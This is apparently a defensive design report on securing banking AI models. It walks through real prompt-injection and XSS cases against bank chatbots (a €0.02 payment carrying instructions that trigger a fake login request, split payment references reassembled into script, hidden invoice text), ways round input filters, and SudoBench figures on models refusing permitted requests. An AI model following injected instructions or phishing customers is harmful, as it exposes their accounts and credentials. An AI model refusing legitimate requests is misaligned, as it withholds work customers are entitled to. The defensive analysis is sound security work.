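| Defence and setting | Measured by | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter, all settings | Shavit | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% | 51.0% → 56.1% |
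| Tool filter, all settings | Betser and colleagues | 24.3% → 4.6% | 71.1% → 62.8% | 60.4% → 56.9% |
| Tool filter, banking | Betser and colleagues | 36.5% → 11.4% | 78.7% → 70.0% | 76.5% → 62.1% |
| AgenTRIM, all settings | Betser and colleagues | 24.3% → 2.3% | 71.1% → 77.1% | 60.4% → 69.2% |
| AgenTRIM, banking | Betser and colleagues | 36.5% → 0.9% | 78.7% → 80.0% | 76.5% → 72.4% |
| Kernel refusal, banking and Slack | Alhindi | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% | 46% → 43% |
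| PAuth, five settings | Sharma and colleagues | 0 of 634 test calls ran without asking the user | 71 of 100 without a prompt; 100 of 100 after rewording | Not reported |

The figures are easier to compare within a row than between rows because Shavit and Betser's team used different versions of GPT-4o. Almost twice as many attacks succeeded against the undefended assistant in one set of tests as in the other.

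PAuth's result is a different kind of measurement. Sharma and colleagues wrote the 634 calls themselves, for example by changing amounts and payees, instead of trying to fool a model. A "blocked" call prompted the user, who could still approve it. Most of the 29 tasks that needed a prompt were vague, such as "check and update my rent payment", which gives no new amount. In the reworded version, the customer states the amount. In real use, either the customer would have to be that precise, or the assistant would have to fill in the details and the customer would have to check them.

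About half of the attacks that still succeeded against Alhindi's kernel used the "send money" function that the task itself required. The kernel could only check whether the assistant was allowed to call that function. Alhindi also granted the assistant exactly the functions used in the benchmark's model answers. A bank couldn't know these functions in advance, so a real system would probably let more attacks through.

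The attack rates in the table come from older models. Shavit also ran a small pilot with GPT-5.2, and none of 20 attacks succeeded, even without a defence. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. The attack text was also years old, and someone targeting a bank would write something new. The old rates are weak evidence of how often an attack would fool a current assistant, but they show how much a limit helps when one does.

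### Do narrow tools make assistants less useful?

*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of AI agents, found that 8 of 35 participants had limited which tools their agents could use or how the agents could use them. One had replaced a flexible agent with a "predefined workflow".

The completion figures partly support the objection. In Betser and colleagues' banking tests, the tool filter lowered completion by 8.7 percentage points without an attack and 14.4 under attack. With 16 tasks, the first figure amounts to between one and two tasks. Alhindi's limits lowered completion by 10 points without an attack. That difference could be chance, but a test with 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss. But in Shavit's re-scoring, the tool filter did not lower completion, and AgenTRIM completed slightly more banking tasks than the undefended assistant when there was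 no attack.

Much of the loss seems to come from restricting lookups. AgenTRIM leaves all its reading tools available until the model proposes a change. When Betser and colleagues labelled every tool high-risk, the assistant completed far fewer tasks, and when they labelled every tool low-risk, attack success rose sharply. Similarly, Shavit found that a list of permitted tools drawn up for each task blocked a necessary call in 16.2% of ordinary tasks. Exempting lookups of the user's own data reduced this to 8.8%, while the share of attacks that reached their harmful step stayed at 9.6%. For a bank, this favours giving the assistant broad access to reading tools, as far as privacy allows, and strictly limiting its writing tools.

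Isolating every tool can make an assistant complete far fewer tasks. Ji and colleagues found that IsolateGPT, which runs each tool separately under its own model, completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an undefended assistant. Their own system, which enforces fixed rules about how data may flow between tools, completed as many as the undefended one.

Having fewer tools can even help an assistant choose the right one. Betser and colleagues watched an assistant that was supposed to update a rent payment keep searching recent transactions, requesting more each time, before it tried the scheduled payments tool. A developer in *The Perils of Agency* described giving an agent very specific tools to avoid this kind of ambiguity.

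The extra checks take time and money. AgenTRIM increased the average time per task from 4.9 to 8.8 seconds and roughly doubled the cost. PAuth's translation step cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task for each service involved.

None of these experiments tested an assistant with no write access. Such an assistant would, by design, fail every task that asks for a payment or a change. Letting it prepare drafts recovers much of the lost usefulness but adds one more screen for the customer. A bank that starts with read-only access can count the requests its assistant turns down and use the count to decide which drafts to offer first.

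## What can still go wrong when the assistant can only read

A read-only assistant still reads text that strangers wrote, and customers trust what it writes. In 2026 two security firms exploited this in assistants that banks had already launched. One firm got an assistant to show a fake request to log in again. The other got a chatbot to display code that could take over the customer's session. Both assistants could do more than look things up, but making them read-only would probably not have stopped the attacks, which worked through what the assistants displayed.

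### A false request to log in again

Blue41, a security company that grew out of a research unit at KU Leuven, began its attack by sending €0.02 to a customer's account, with instructions for the assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked a routine question, such as "Show me my recent transactions", the assistant retrieved this payment along with the others. It then followed the instructions and asked the customer to prove their identity again, as if the bank required it. The attacker didn't need access to the customer's phone or any contact with them beyond the payment.

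This is a form of phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or codes. Many customers have learned to distrust emails that ask them to log in, but this request came from the bank's own assistant, inside its app, and could mention real transactions. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) reported a similar problem with ChatGPT, in which text hidden in a web page could appear in ChatGPT's summary of the page.

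The first version of Blue41's post, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), named the bank as bunq. The current version describes it only as a leading European bank.

The test showed that a stranger can use a tiny payment to control what a bank's assistant tells a customer. It was a controlled demonstration, and Blue41 doesn't report that anyone gave up a password or lost money, or say how many attempts it needed. In a forum discussion of the test, a reader objected that the victim would have to receive an odd payment, ask about it and then click a link. Replying in *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, tvissers (2026), who co-wrote the post, agreed that this was "not a one-click account takeover". But he said the customer didn't have to ask about the odd payment, because any question that made the assistant fetch recent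 transactions would be enough.

Blue41 sells software that monitors the behaviour of AI agents, and its post recommends such monitoring and ends by inviting readers to book a meeting. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about how much weight the post gives to monitoring, though not to doubt that the attack worked. Blue41 reports that the fixes, which it checked together with the bank, solved the problem. But it lists only the options they discussed, so other banks can't tell which changes made the difference.

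### Code in a chatbot's reply

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in the chatbot of the firm's business bank, which it doesn't name. A researcher asked the chatbot to add a payee whose name contained a fragment of web page code, and the browser ran the code instead of displaying it as text. Security researchers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS, because an attacker's code runs inside a page that belongs to someone else. The researcher had a harmless test script running within two minutes of first using the chatbot.

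The firm then built a version that loaded a larger script from an outside server. This script used the customer's login to request their email address from the bank and sent it to the outside server. The researchers went no further, but nothing restricted the script to email addresses.

A read-only token gives no protection here because it limits only the assistant, and the script ran in the customer's browser with the full powers of the customer's own login. The researchers judged that multi-factor authentication was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account. That is a good argument for step-up authentication, which can still stop a payment after an attacker has bypassed every limit on the assistant. But it protects only the actions that require it, and most banks let a logged-in customer read statements without it. A script that controls the page could also try to mislead the customer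 about what they are approving, unless the approval happens on a separate channel.

The attack still required customers to paste the code into their own chat, so Positive Security looked for ways to deliver it from outside. In one demonstration, the researchers hid the code and some instructions in a PDF invoice as white text on a white background. When the customer uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add the payee, the script ran.

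The other route used payment references. SEPA, the European payment system, limits references to 140 characters and forbids some characters that web code needs, so this kind of attack would be very unlikely to work on an ordinary banking website. The researchers wrote the code in permitted characters and split it between two one-cent payments, then got around both limits by asking the model to reassemble it.

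The evidence for this second route is weaker. Positive Security was wary of sending many such payments through live banking systems, so it repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own prompt, which was not necessary in the invoice demonstration. The test showed that the chatbot could turn permitted text into working code, but not that a customer who simply asked for this month's transactions would have triggered the attack, although the post's summary says they could.

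The researchers also did not establish whether the code would have run on the screens of the bank's support staff. If it had, an attacker might have reached an employee's account, because the bank's system automatically forwarded one of the test conversations to a human agent.

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank at first thought users could trigger it only in their own sessions. It announced a fix on 15 July, about two and a half hours after acknowledging the report, and a quick retest suggested that the chat now displayed such code as text. Positive Security also sells security services, but it was testing its own bank, and it published the dates, the bank's responses and videos of both demonstrations.

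Other companies have made the same mistake. ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot* describes how researchers used a single 400-character prompt to steal session cookies, the small files that keep someone logged in.

### Three conditions for a leak

According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and can send data out. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an assistant that combines all three is easy to exploit.

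A question about food spending can meet all three conditions. The transactions are private, a stranger may have written one of the payment references, and the way out can be an image. If the model follows an injected instruction to include an image whose web address contains the customer's balance, the app sends the balance to the attacker's server when it loads the image. The customer may see only a broken image, or nothing.

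Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these three conditions into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an assistant should meet no more than two of them within a session unless a person supervises it. Meta widens the third condition, communicating with the outside, to include changing anything. A read-only default therefore meets only part of the rule, and a bank also has to block outside communication.

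Closing the channels through which an assistant could send data out is usually the best choice for a bank. An assistant without private data could only answer general questions, as BBVA's app inside ChatGPT does. One without access to text from outsiders couldn't read an invoice or explain an unfamiliar payment. But a customer who asks about last month's spending loses almost nothing if the reply can't load an image from an unknown website.

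Meta excludes misinformation in the assistant's reply from the rule, counting it among the less serious results of prompt injection. In a bank, however, that misinformation could be a false login request, and a customer who types their password into the attacker's page could lose the whole account. This deception can work even when the assistant can't send anything, because the customer sends the password. Some of the defences below therefore address deception.

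| Defence | Condition it removes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out fields the question doesn't need | Untrusted text, and some private data | An attack through a field the question does need |
| Encode output | A way out, by stopping code and images | Misleading text |
| Block outside links, images and scripts | A way out | Misleading text, or a leak through a permitted site |
| Never request credentials in chat | None, but it makes a false request easier to recognize | Some customers comply anyway |
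| Monitor behaviour | None, but it can shorten an attack | Harm before anyone reacts |

### Why input filters failed

Both banks seem to have had filters against malicious input, but Blue41 found that bunq's filters missed the payment description Blue41 had written because nothing in it looked malicious on its own. The text resembled ordinary transaction data and became dangerous only when the assistant put it in the model's context and wrote a reply. A filter could easily have recognized a cruder injection that told the model to ignore its previous instructions.

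Positive Security ran into filters several times. Something blocked a well-known form of its test code, so the researcher used a less common form from a public list, which worked. Blunt orders addressed to the AI were more likely to trigger the safeguards than a plausible business reason for repeating the payee's full name. A filter that searched the payment references for web code would have found none, because the code didn't exist until the model assembled it.

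In both cases, the filter would have had to predict what the model would do with the text. Willison is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. The low cost of each attempt supports his view. An attacker could send €0.02 payments to 10,000 customers for €200, and a filter that caught 95% of them would let 500 through. A bank might well notice so many payments at once, but the attacker could spread them out over time.

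Another common idea is to mark retrieved text as data that the model should not obey. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested this on GPT-4o, now an old model. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time with no defence and 71% with markers around the data, a difference that could be chance. With Llama 3.3, another older model, markers reduced the rate from 64% to 55%. A sanitizer, which cleans the text that tools return before the model reads it, cut GPT-4o's rate to 12%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 68.5% to 63.5%. But the attacks in this test used open instructions to ignore earlier context, and text written to blend in, like Blue41's, would be harder to clean.

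Filters are still worth having because they stop careless attackers at little cost. Blue41 likewise recommends them as one layer among several.

### Giving the model less to read

A bank can often keep an attacker's text away from the model. Blue41 advises against passing on any field that the customer's question doesn't require. To add up food spending, the model needs dates, amounts and merchants, but not the messages attached to other people's transfers. It also doesn't need incoming payments, such as the €0.02 payment in Blue41's example. If the "list transactions" tool can filter for outgoing card payments, the bank's software can remove the attacker's text before the model sees it.

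Blue41 includes merchant data among the fields that can carry instructions, so merchant names are not entirely safe, but setting up a merchant is probably more trouble for an attacker than sending a two-cent payment.

Sometimes the customer wants to see a payment reference. A reader in the forum discussion suggested that the model write a placeholder, which the app would replace with the real text after the model had finished. The customer would then see the reference without the model ever reading it. The app would have to display it as plain text, because the reference might contain a false message or a link.

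Placeholders don't help with questions about the meaning of the text, such as which payments were for business meals. To answer these, a bank could give the references to a separate copy of the model that has no tools and sees no other data. If that copy can return only a category from a fixed list, such as "meals" or "travel", an injected instruction could cause a payment to be put in the wrong category but couldn't cause a message to be sent to the customer. The bank would pay for an extra model call, and customers could ask only about the categories it had planned for.

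Uploaded documents are harder to handle, because reading them is the whole point. There the bank has to rely more on controlling the reply.

### Controlling what a reply can contain

Output encoding directly addresses the flaw Positive Security found. Before displaying a reply, the app converts any characters that a browser would read as code into a form the browser shows as ordinary text. Web developers have done this for decades with text that users type, and they need to do the same with the model's output. Although that output comes from the bank's own system, it may repeat what an attacker wrote.

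A safeguard can also fail because it acts too late. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. One click on a link made the assistant search the victim's mailbox and put what it found, which could include security codes, into the address of an image. Microsoft's software neutralized code in replies only after the assistant had finished writing, when the browser had already displayed part of the reply and requested the image. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. A bank whose assistant shows its answers word by word should encode each piece before displaying it.

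A second layer is a content security policy, a list that tells the browser where a page may load scripts and images from. The bank that Positive Security tested had no such policy to stop its page from loading the outside script. Such a list needs maintenance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that in 2025 the list used by Salesforce, a seller of customer-management software, included a domain whose registration had expired, so an attacker could buy it cheaply and have stolen data sent there. Salesforce took back the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output.

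Even a domain run by a trusted company can pass data to an attacker. Microsoft's policy for Copilot allowed images from its own search engine, Bing. Varonis found that Bing would fetch any address included in the request, so the data reached the attacker's server through Bing.

For a bank, the safest list is very short. Google's Gemini refuses to display images from outside addresses, according to a statement quoted by the security company Checkmarx. A banking chat could go further and show no images or links from the model. If the customer needs another screen, the model can choose from a fixed set of destinations, such as "card settings", and the app can draw the button. An attacker could then at worst send the customer to the wrong screen in the bank's own app.

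Data can still leave through channels that don't look like web traffic, such as email. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire tested customer-service chatbots over a few weekends and earned more than $50,000 for reporting flaws. Many chatbots offer to email a transcript of the conversation. De Ceukelaire found that some didn't properly check who was asking, and he used the feature to send phishing messages to other people from a company's own address. In a bank, the transcript might also contain balances and payments. Developers may not think of this feature as a tool, particularly if it came with the chat software. The bank should send transcripts only to the address on file or keep them inside the app.

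### Keeping credentials out of the chat

Blocking links would weaken the attack that Blue41 demonstrated, but the assistant's replies could still deceive customers, because encoding doesn't filter out false statements. A reply could give the customer a phone number to call, or ask them to type a security code into the chat, where another injected instruction might cause the assistant to send it out.

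The bank can instead make such requests easy to recognize by never making them itself. The assistant should never ask for a password, a PIN or a one-time code, and it should never send the customer to a login page. When the customer needs to authenticate, the bank's ordinary software should open the app's own login screen. Any request for credentials in the chat is then false. The bank can display this rule beside the chat box, in a part of the screen that the model can't change. The app can also reject messages that look like a one-time code before they reach the model.

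The system prompt can't enforce this rule, just as it can't protect the account. A check on finished replies can catch obvious requests for a password, but an attacker can keep rewording the request until one version gets through.

Customers also have to know the rule. The Association of German Banks already warns them in general terms. Dang's *Prompt Injection*, on the association's website, explains that criminals can manipulate an AI system into asking for personal information. That advice concerns AI systems that summarize websites and documents, and customers may not think to apply it to their bank's own assistant. The rule is also harder to apply if bank staff sometimes ask for a code in a chat, because customers then have to work out whether they are chatting with a person or the assistant.

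### Monitoring

Some attacks will get past all of this, so Blue41 recommends watching for changes in how the assistant behaves. A compromised assistant may start including outside links, leave out information it normally shows, or call tools that don't fit the question. A read-only banking assistant has a narrow job, which should make unusual behaviour easier to spot than in a general-purpose one. But Blue41's post gives no detection or false alarm rates, so readers can't judge from it how well the company's own product does this.

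Monitoring works best when the bank checks a reply before displaying it. The customer waits a little longer but may never see the false request. If the bank checks afterwards, it can still warn the customer, stop the assistant from reading the attacker's payment description and look for the same text in other accounts.

The monitoring screens need protection as well. PromptArmor, another security company, found that OpenAI's log viewer displayed images in a model's replies. An attacker could plant instructions in data that an app would later read. When a developer opened the log because the app had flagged the reply for review, the viewer requested the image, which sent the user's data to the attacker. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and began working on a fix. A bank should encode the assistant's replies on its own employees' screens as strictly as it does in the customer's app.

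## Tying permissions to the customer and their role

Even a read-only assistant can do serious harm if it reads the wrong account. Restricting its tools limits what it can do, but not whose money and data it can access. The bank also needs an access rule that covers both the logged-in person and the assistant working for them.

### Three sets of permissions

Under this rule, the assistant may take an action only if the customer may take it, the assistant may take it and the current task covers it. Written as sets, where ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common:

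allowed = customer ∩ assistant ∩ task

Each set of permissions contains actions on particular accounts, such as "read transactions on account 4471", because permission to read one account does not cover any other. Suppose a sole account holder uses an assistant that can look things up, draft payments and freeze cards.

| Action | Customer may | Assistant may | "What did I spend on food?" covers it | "Pay my landlord" covers it |
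|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read own transactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft a payment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send a payment | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Freeze own card | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read a stranger's transactions | No | Yes | No | No |

For the food question, only reading the customer's own transactions is in all three sets. For the landlord request, drafting the payment is too. Sending it is not, because the assistant isn't allowed to, so the customer sends the payment on the ordinary screen. In the last row, the assistant has permission because it serves every customer. If someone asked it for a stranger's transactions, the task would arguably cover them too, and only the customer set would prevent the leak.

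Two of the three sets are standard in business software. In Microsoft's example, an application with permission to read all files on behalf of a user called Tom can open only the files that Tom can open. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls this overlap between the application's permissions and the user's the "effective permission". Microsoft also limits an AI agent's own set by blocking several high-risk permissions, including full control of all user accounts.

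ATH Protocol, a scheme for giving agents access to online services, adds the third set. Its token contains only the permissions that the service has approved for the agent, that the user has consented to, and that the agent has requested for this task. If a manipulated agent requested every permission, the third set would limit nothing, but the other two would still apply because intersecting sets can only remove permissions. A bank can therefore tolerate some mistakes in working out which permissions a task needs, provided that the customer and assistant sets are right.

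Nothing the assistant reads during a task can add to any of the sets of permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, distinguish information that helps with a decision from the authority to make it. A landlord's email may explain why the rent has gone up, but it can't authorize a larger payment.

### Taking the customer's identity from the session

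The customer set is useful only if the bank's systems can identify the customer making the request. They should take the customer's identity from the authenticated session, which the app opens when the customer logs in, and never from an account number that the model supplies.

Suppose Ana, whose account number is 4471, types, "Show my November transactions. My account is 4472." She may have mistyped the number, or she may be trying to read someone else's account. An instruction hidden in a payment reference could also make the model replace her account number with another one.

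| Step | Unsound design | Sound design |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The app confirms that the customer is Ana | The app confirms that the customer is Ana |
| Tool call | The model writes the dates and account 4472 | The model can write only the dates |
| Account | The software passes on 4472 | The software finds Ana's account from her session |
| Token | The assistant's own, valid for every account | Issued to the assistant for Ana's session |
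| Backend check | Does the token allow reading? | Does it allow reading, and may Ana see this account? |
| Result | A stranger's transactions | Ana's own transactions |

Each check in the unsound design works as intended, but none verifies that the account is Ana's. In the sound design, the tool doesn't accept an account number, so a substituted one can't be passed to it. If a developer later added an account number field by mistake, the backend check would still reject the call. A customer with several accounts can choose between labels such as "current" and "savings", which the software matches to that customer's accounts.

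This rule covers the account that data or money comes from. A new payee's account number belongs to someone else, so the customer has to enter or confirm it.

Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) describes almost the same flaw. In its example of a transaction search, the model filled in the user ID along with the dates and search words, so a customer could add a sentence claiming a different ID. Microsoft's engineers removed the ID from the values the model supplies and had ordinary code take it from the login. They also advised passing the user's identity on to the systems that hold the data. If those systems receive only the program's own service identity, an attacker who gets past the first protection could try one ID after another and read everyone's records.

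Quarkslab, a security company, tested the flaw on a medical assistant it had built for the test. A patient could get another patient's history by asking for it by number. Quarkslab then used the system prompt to tell the model to discuss only the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. But when the patient uploaded a web page with a hidden note asking for the other patient's records, the model fetched them. The attack failed once the tool checked the requested number against the logged-in session. The model was old, and a current one might have ignored the note, but the check works with any model.

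The same mistake has exposed real customers' data. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) recounts a public report about a shop's chatbot that looked up any order number it was given. The numbers were predictable, so an outsider could work through them and collect other customers' email and delivery addresses.

Web developers made this error long before chatbots. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 100 published bug reports, also found it in functions that change data. In one case, an attacker could delete someone else's Mozilla account by sending the victim's email address from the attacker's own session. The Instagram takeovers had a similar cause, since Meta's system trusted an email address given in the chat.

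An email address can't replace a login either. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a flaw that a researcher found in 2025 in the assistant of ServiceNow, a workplace software company. The system linked accounts using an email address and a secret that was the same everywhere. An attacker who knew an administrator's address could act as that administrator without passing multi-factor authentication.

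### Acting for the customer without becoming the customer

The token for Ana's session should identify both Ana and the assistant. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) contrasts impersonation, in which the agent takes on the user's identity, with delegation, in which it keeps its own identity and receives limited privileges. Impersonation gives the assistant all of Ana's powers, just as reusing her login token would. The bank also cannot tell from its records whether Ana or the impersonating assistant made a request, which could matter in a dispute over a payment.

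Microsoft (2026) observes that teams consistently fail to establish whether an agent is using its own identity, the user's or a mix of both. Surapani and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

### Why the model shouldn't apply the rule itself

A bank could instead give the model a list of the customer's permissions and let it decide. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models in a simulated consulting firm. It used 135 pairs of requests, and the two requests in each pair differed only in one fact about who had authority. To pass a pair, a model had to carry out the authorized request and refuse the other.

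Without any information about authority, the models passed 5.8% of the pairs and carried out 60% of the forbidden requests. With the permission list and a label showing who had written each document, they passed 49%, but still carried out about one in seven forbidden requests and failed to complete 37% of the permitted ones. Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on permitted requests and found that in 22% the model had refused because the data seemed sensitive, without mentioning permissions. A banking assistant that did the same might refuse to show customers their own salary payments.

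The researchers calculated that software blocking every forbidden call would raise the pass rate only to 63%, because software can't make the model attempt a call it should have made. A bank therefore has to test how often its assistant turns down legitimate requests, as well as enforce backend checks. The tests date from April and May 2026, so newer models may be better at avoiding forbidden calls and making permitted ones. But checking whether Ana may read account 4472 is a simple database lookup, so there is little reason to leave it to any model.

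### Roles, attributes and relationships

Quarkslab's comparison of two numbers works when each person may see only their own records. In a bank, it would lock out a carer or bookkeeper who is authorized to see someone else's account. The bank therefore needs a record of what each person may do on each account, which it can organize in several ways.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, and people get them by holding a role. For example, every "bookkeeper" can prepare payments. Attribute-based access control decides each request from facts about the person, the account, the action and the circumstances. For example, a rule can let a bookkeeper prepare payments of up to £5,000 from accounts that are not frozen. A related method, relationship-based access control, uses links such as "Ana owns account 4471".

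Surapani and colleagues find role-based and attribute-based permissions each inadequate alone for agents and recommend combining them. Roles are simple to manage but too broad to decide individual requests. Attributes are more precise, but inaccurate ones can lead to wrong decisions. If the model supplies an attribute, such as the purpose of a payment, it influences its own permissions. A bank should therefore take attributes from its own records and use the model's description of a payment only as a label.

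### One payment request from six people

Suppose six people each ask an assistant to "pay £900 to a new payee". The assistant can draft payments but not send them, except for the call-centre employee's internal assistant, which can only look things up. The table assumes common account arrangements, which vary between banks.

| Who asks | What that person may do | What the assistant does | Who completes the payment |
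|---|---|---|---|
| Sole holder | Add payees and pay | Drafts the payment | The holder |
| Joint holder | Pay alone, or only with the other holder | Drafts the payment | One holder or both, depending on the account agreement |
| Carer with view-only rights | See balances and transactions | Declines | The account holder, separately |
| Company bookkeeper | Prepare payments | Drafts the payment for the bookkeeper to submit | The director |
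| Company director | Approve payments prepared by others | Shows the bookkeeper's pending payment | The director |
| Call-centre employee | See the account of the customer on the line | Declines and explains how the customer can pay | The customer, in their own app |

If a joint account requires approval from both holders, each has to give it in their own session. The assistant can't accept one holder's word that the other agrees.

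The carer's limits apply only if the carer uses a separate login. If the carer uses the account holder's password, the session identifies the account holder, and the carer gets full powers. A bank that makes view-only logins easy to set up gives families less reason to share passwords.

The company wants two people involved in every payment, so the director must not approve a payment that the director also prepared. A role can't express this because it doesn't record who prepared which payment, but an attribute rule can compare the preparer's name with the approver's. If the director asks to pay a new payee without involving the bookkeeper, the assistant can explain that someone else has to prepare the payment.

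Preparing and approving payments also have to be kept separate for assistants, as they were in Alhindi's team of payment agents. Crawford (2026) writes in *The Permissions Model for Agentic Banking* that Meow, the business account provider, uses different types of agent identity for the two tasks, so an agent can't approve a payment it prepared. The director should also check the payee and the amount on the ordinary screen instead of relying on the assistant's summary.

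A call-centre employee's session identifies the employee, who may deal with dozens of customers a day. Permissions based on role alone would let every call-centre employee read every account at any time. An attribute rule can restrict access to accounts whose customers are on the line and have passed the bank's identity checks. The internal assistant should take the customer's identity from the call record, for the same reason that Ana's assistant takes hers from the session. Otherwise an employee could read a neighbour's account by typing in the account number.

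### Broad service accounts in a working system

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a financial institution that gave agents more access than they needed. The agents checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. They verified documents, fetched credit bureau data and looked up the institution's policies. About four in five cases went through on the same day.

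The agents logged in through service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. The institution's access system could not limit such an account to one agent's task, so by default the accounts had broad permissions on the live systems. Access reviews then found permissions that no role justified, because roles were based on employees' job descriptions and nobody had written one for an agent that handles a single case.

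The reviews found no agent that had misused a tool. The excess permissions still counted as a failure because the institution had to show auditors that an agent could not have exceeded its task, which a log with no recorded misuse doesn't prove. Guda and colleagues argue that regulation makes least privilege something a company must be able to prove, not just a sensible precaution. A bank's assistant with an unused payment permission may therefore fail an audit even if its developers have hidden the payment tool from the model.

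Their solution is to check, before every tool call, that the agent's role and workflow allow it. They also required a case number in each call so that auditors could trace it to an applicant, which meant changing every existing tool. They acknowledge that the check can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it properly holds, or correct a role that someone set up wrongly. It also fails if any program can bypass it to reach a tool, which they consider the main practical danger.

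Guda and colleagues are practitioners reporting on their own system. They don't name the institution, and its audit records are confidential, so outsiders can't check the finding or learn how excessive the permissions were. Their published code runs on synthetic data and did not produce the live system's results. They do report several of their own failures, including a period when the agents applied an outdated policy and asked some customers for unnecessary extra checks. The access finding is also plausible because the problem requires only a login system designed for employees, not an attacker or unusual technology.

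### Are roles too coarse for agents?

Crawford argues that "a role is too coarse for an agent". Business accounts typically offer four to six roles, such as owner, controller, bookkeeper and read-only, but Crawford estimates that a company using agents needs ten to thirty kinds of identity. Meow sells the more detailed alternative, but the argument doesn't depend on its product. An assistant answering one question needs almost none of the permissions in a bookkeeper's role, which has to cover everything the bookkeeper might do in a year.

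*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much risk different permission limits removed, using 600 office tasks for an invented company. Noyan weighted 15 permissions by risk and compared each limit with an agent that held all 15. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted risk. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted the permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

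However, the system withheld at least one required permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks, above the 10% maximum that Noyan had set beforehand for real use. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the system removed wrongly. A general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a required permission in only 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones more often. An attacker who can influence the task description might also get the system to grant unnecessary permissions, though never more than the role allows.

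Roles should set the outer limit on permissions, and the task should narrow them further. Some would replace roles altogether. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) builds on task-based access control, which grants permissions when a task starts and withdraws them when it ends. But the task doesn't show whether the person requesting it is authorised. If the carer asks for a payment, the task requires permission to make one, and only the carer's role shows that the bank should refuse.

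Meow also limits permissions by dollar amount. According to Crawford, each agent gets its own token for one user, with limits such as $10,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. Meow checks the current limits whenever the agent acts, so a reduction takes effect without a new token. Crawford is the only source for how well this works.

A bank's own assistant has an easier job than Noyan's office agents because customers ask for a fairly small range of things. The bank can write the permissions for common tasks by hand, such as reading card transactions for a spending question. When the assistant doesn't recognize a task, it can fall back to lookups within the customer's role. If that turns out to be the wrong guess, the customer would usually just have to use the ordinary payment screen.

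## Deciding when to require stronger authentication

Permissions limit what Ana's assistant can do while she is logged in, but they can't show whether Ana is still the person typing or someone else has picked up her unlocked phone. Step-up authentication addresses this by requiring new proof of her identity before certain actions. The bank has to choose those actions carefully because every prompt takes up honest customers' time.

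### The triggers

Six facts about a request can help the bank decide. The rules in the table are suggestions for an ordinary personal account.

| Trigger | Possible rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Class of action | Always ask before an access change | A thief redirecting the customer's security codes |
| Amount | Ask above £100 | A large loss from one request |
| New payee | Ask before the first payment | An account number from a poisoned invoice |
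| Device or location | Ask if the bank hasn't seen this phone before | A stolen password |
| Recent reset | Ask before every payment for three days after a change of password or phone number | A takeover in progress |
| Age of last authentication | Ask if it is more than five minutes old | A borrowed or unattended phone |

As with the attributes behind permissions, the bank's software should read all six from its own records, not from the model.

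An action's class matters most because it sets the default. Lookups, drafts and reversible changes, such as freezing a card, normally go ahead without an authentication prompt. Money leaving the account and access changes normally require one. Some lookups should require one too. *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, issued in 2021 by the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, includes the sensitivity and quantity of information among the signs of a high-risk transaction, along with the amount, the likelihood of fraud and whether the transaction can be reversed. By that measure, a customer exporting a year of statements should have to authenticate again.

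An unfamiliar location is a good reason to ask for stronger authentication, but attackers can fake a familiar one, so it is a poor reason to skip that step. The attackers who took over Instagram accounts used a VPN to appear to be near their targets, and FFIEC warns that location, internet address and browser cookies are ineffective if a bank relies on any of them alone.

After a reset, a code sent to the phone number on file may go to an impostor who has just changed that number. The guidance therefore gives examples such as sending the code to a device, or calling back on a number, that the bank had on record before the change.

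Using the age of the last authentication raises a problem that older banking apps didn't have, because an assistant may go on making tool calls for several minutes after the customer has put the phone down. If those calls count as activity, they keep the session from becoming idle, so only the customer's own actions should restart the idle timer.

### How many prompts are worth it

Suppose customers send an assistant 100,000 requests a month. Of these, 95,000 are lookups, 4,000 are minor changes such as renaming a savings pot, and 1,000 are high-risk actions such as paying someone new or replacing a phone number.

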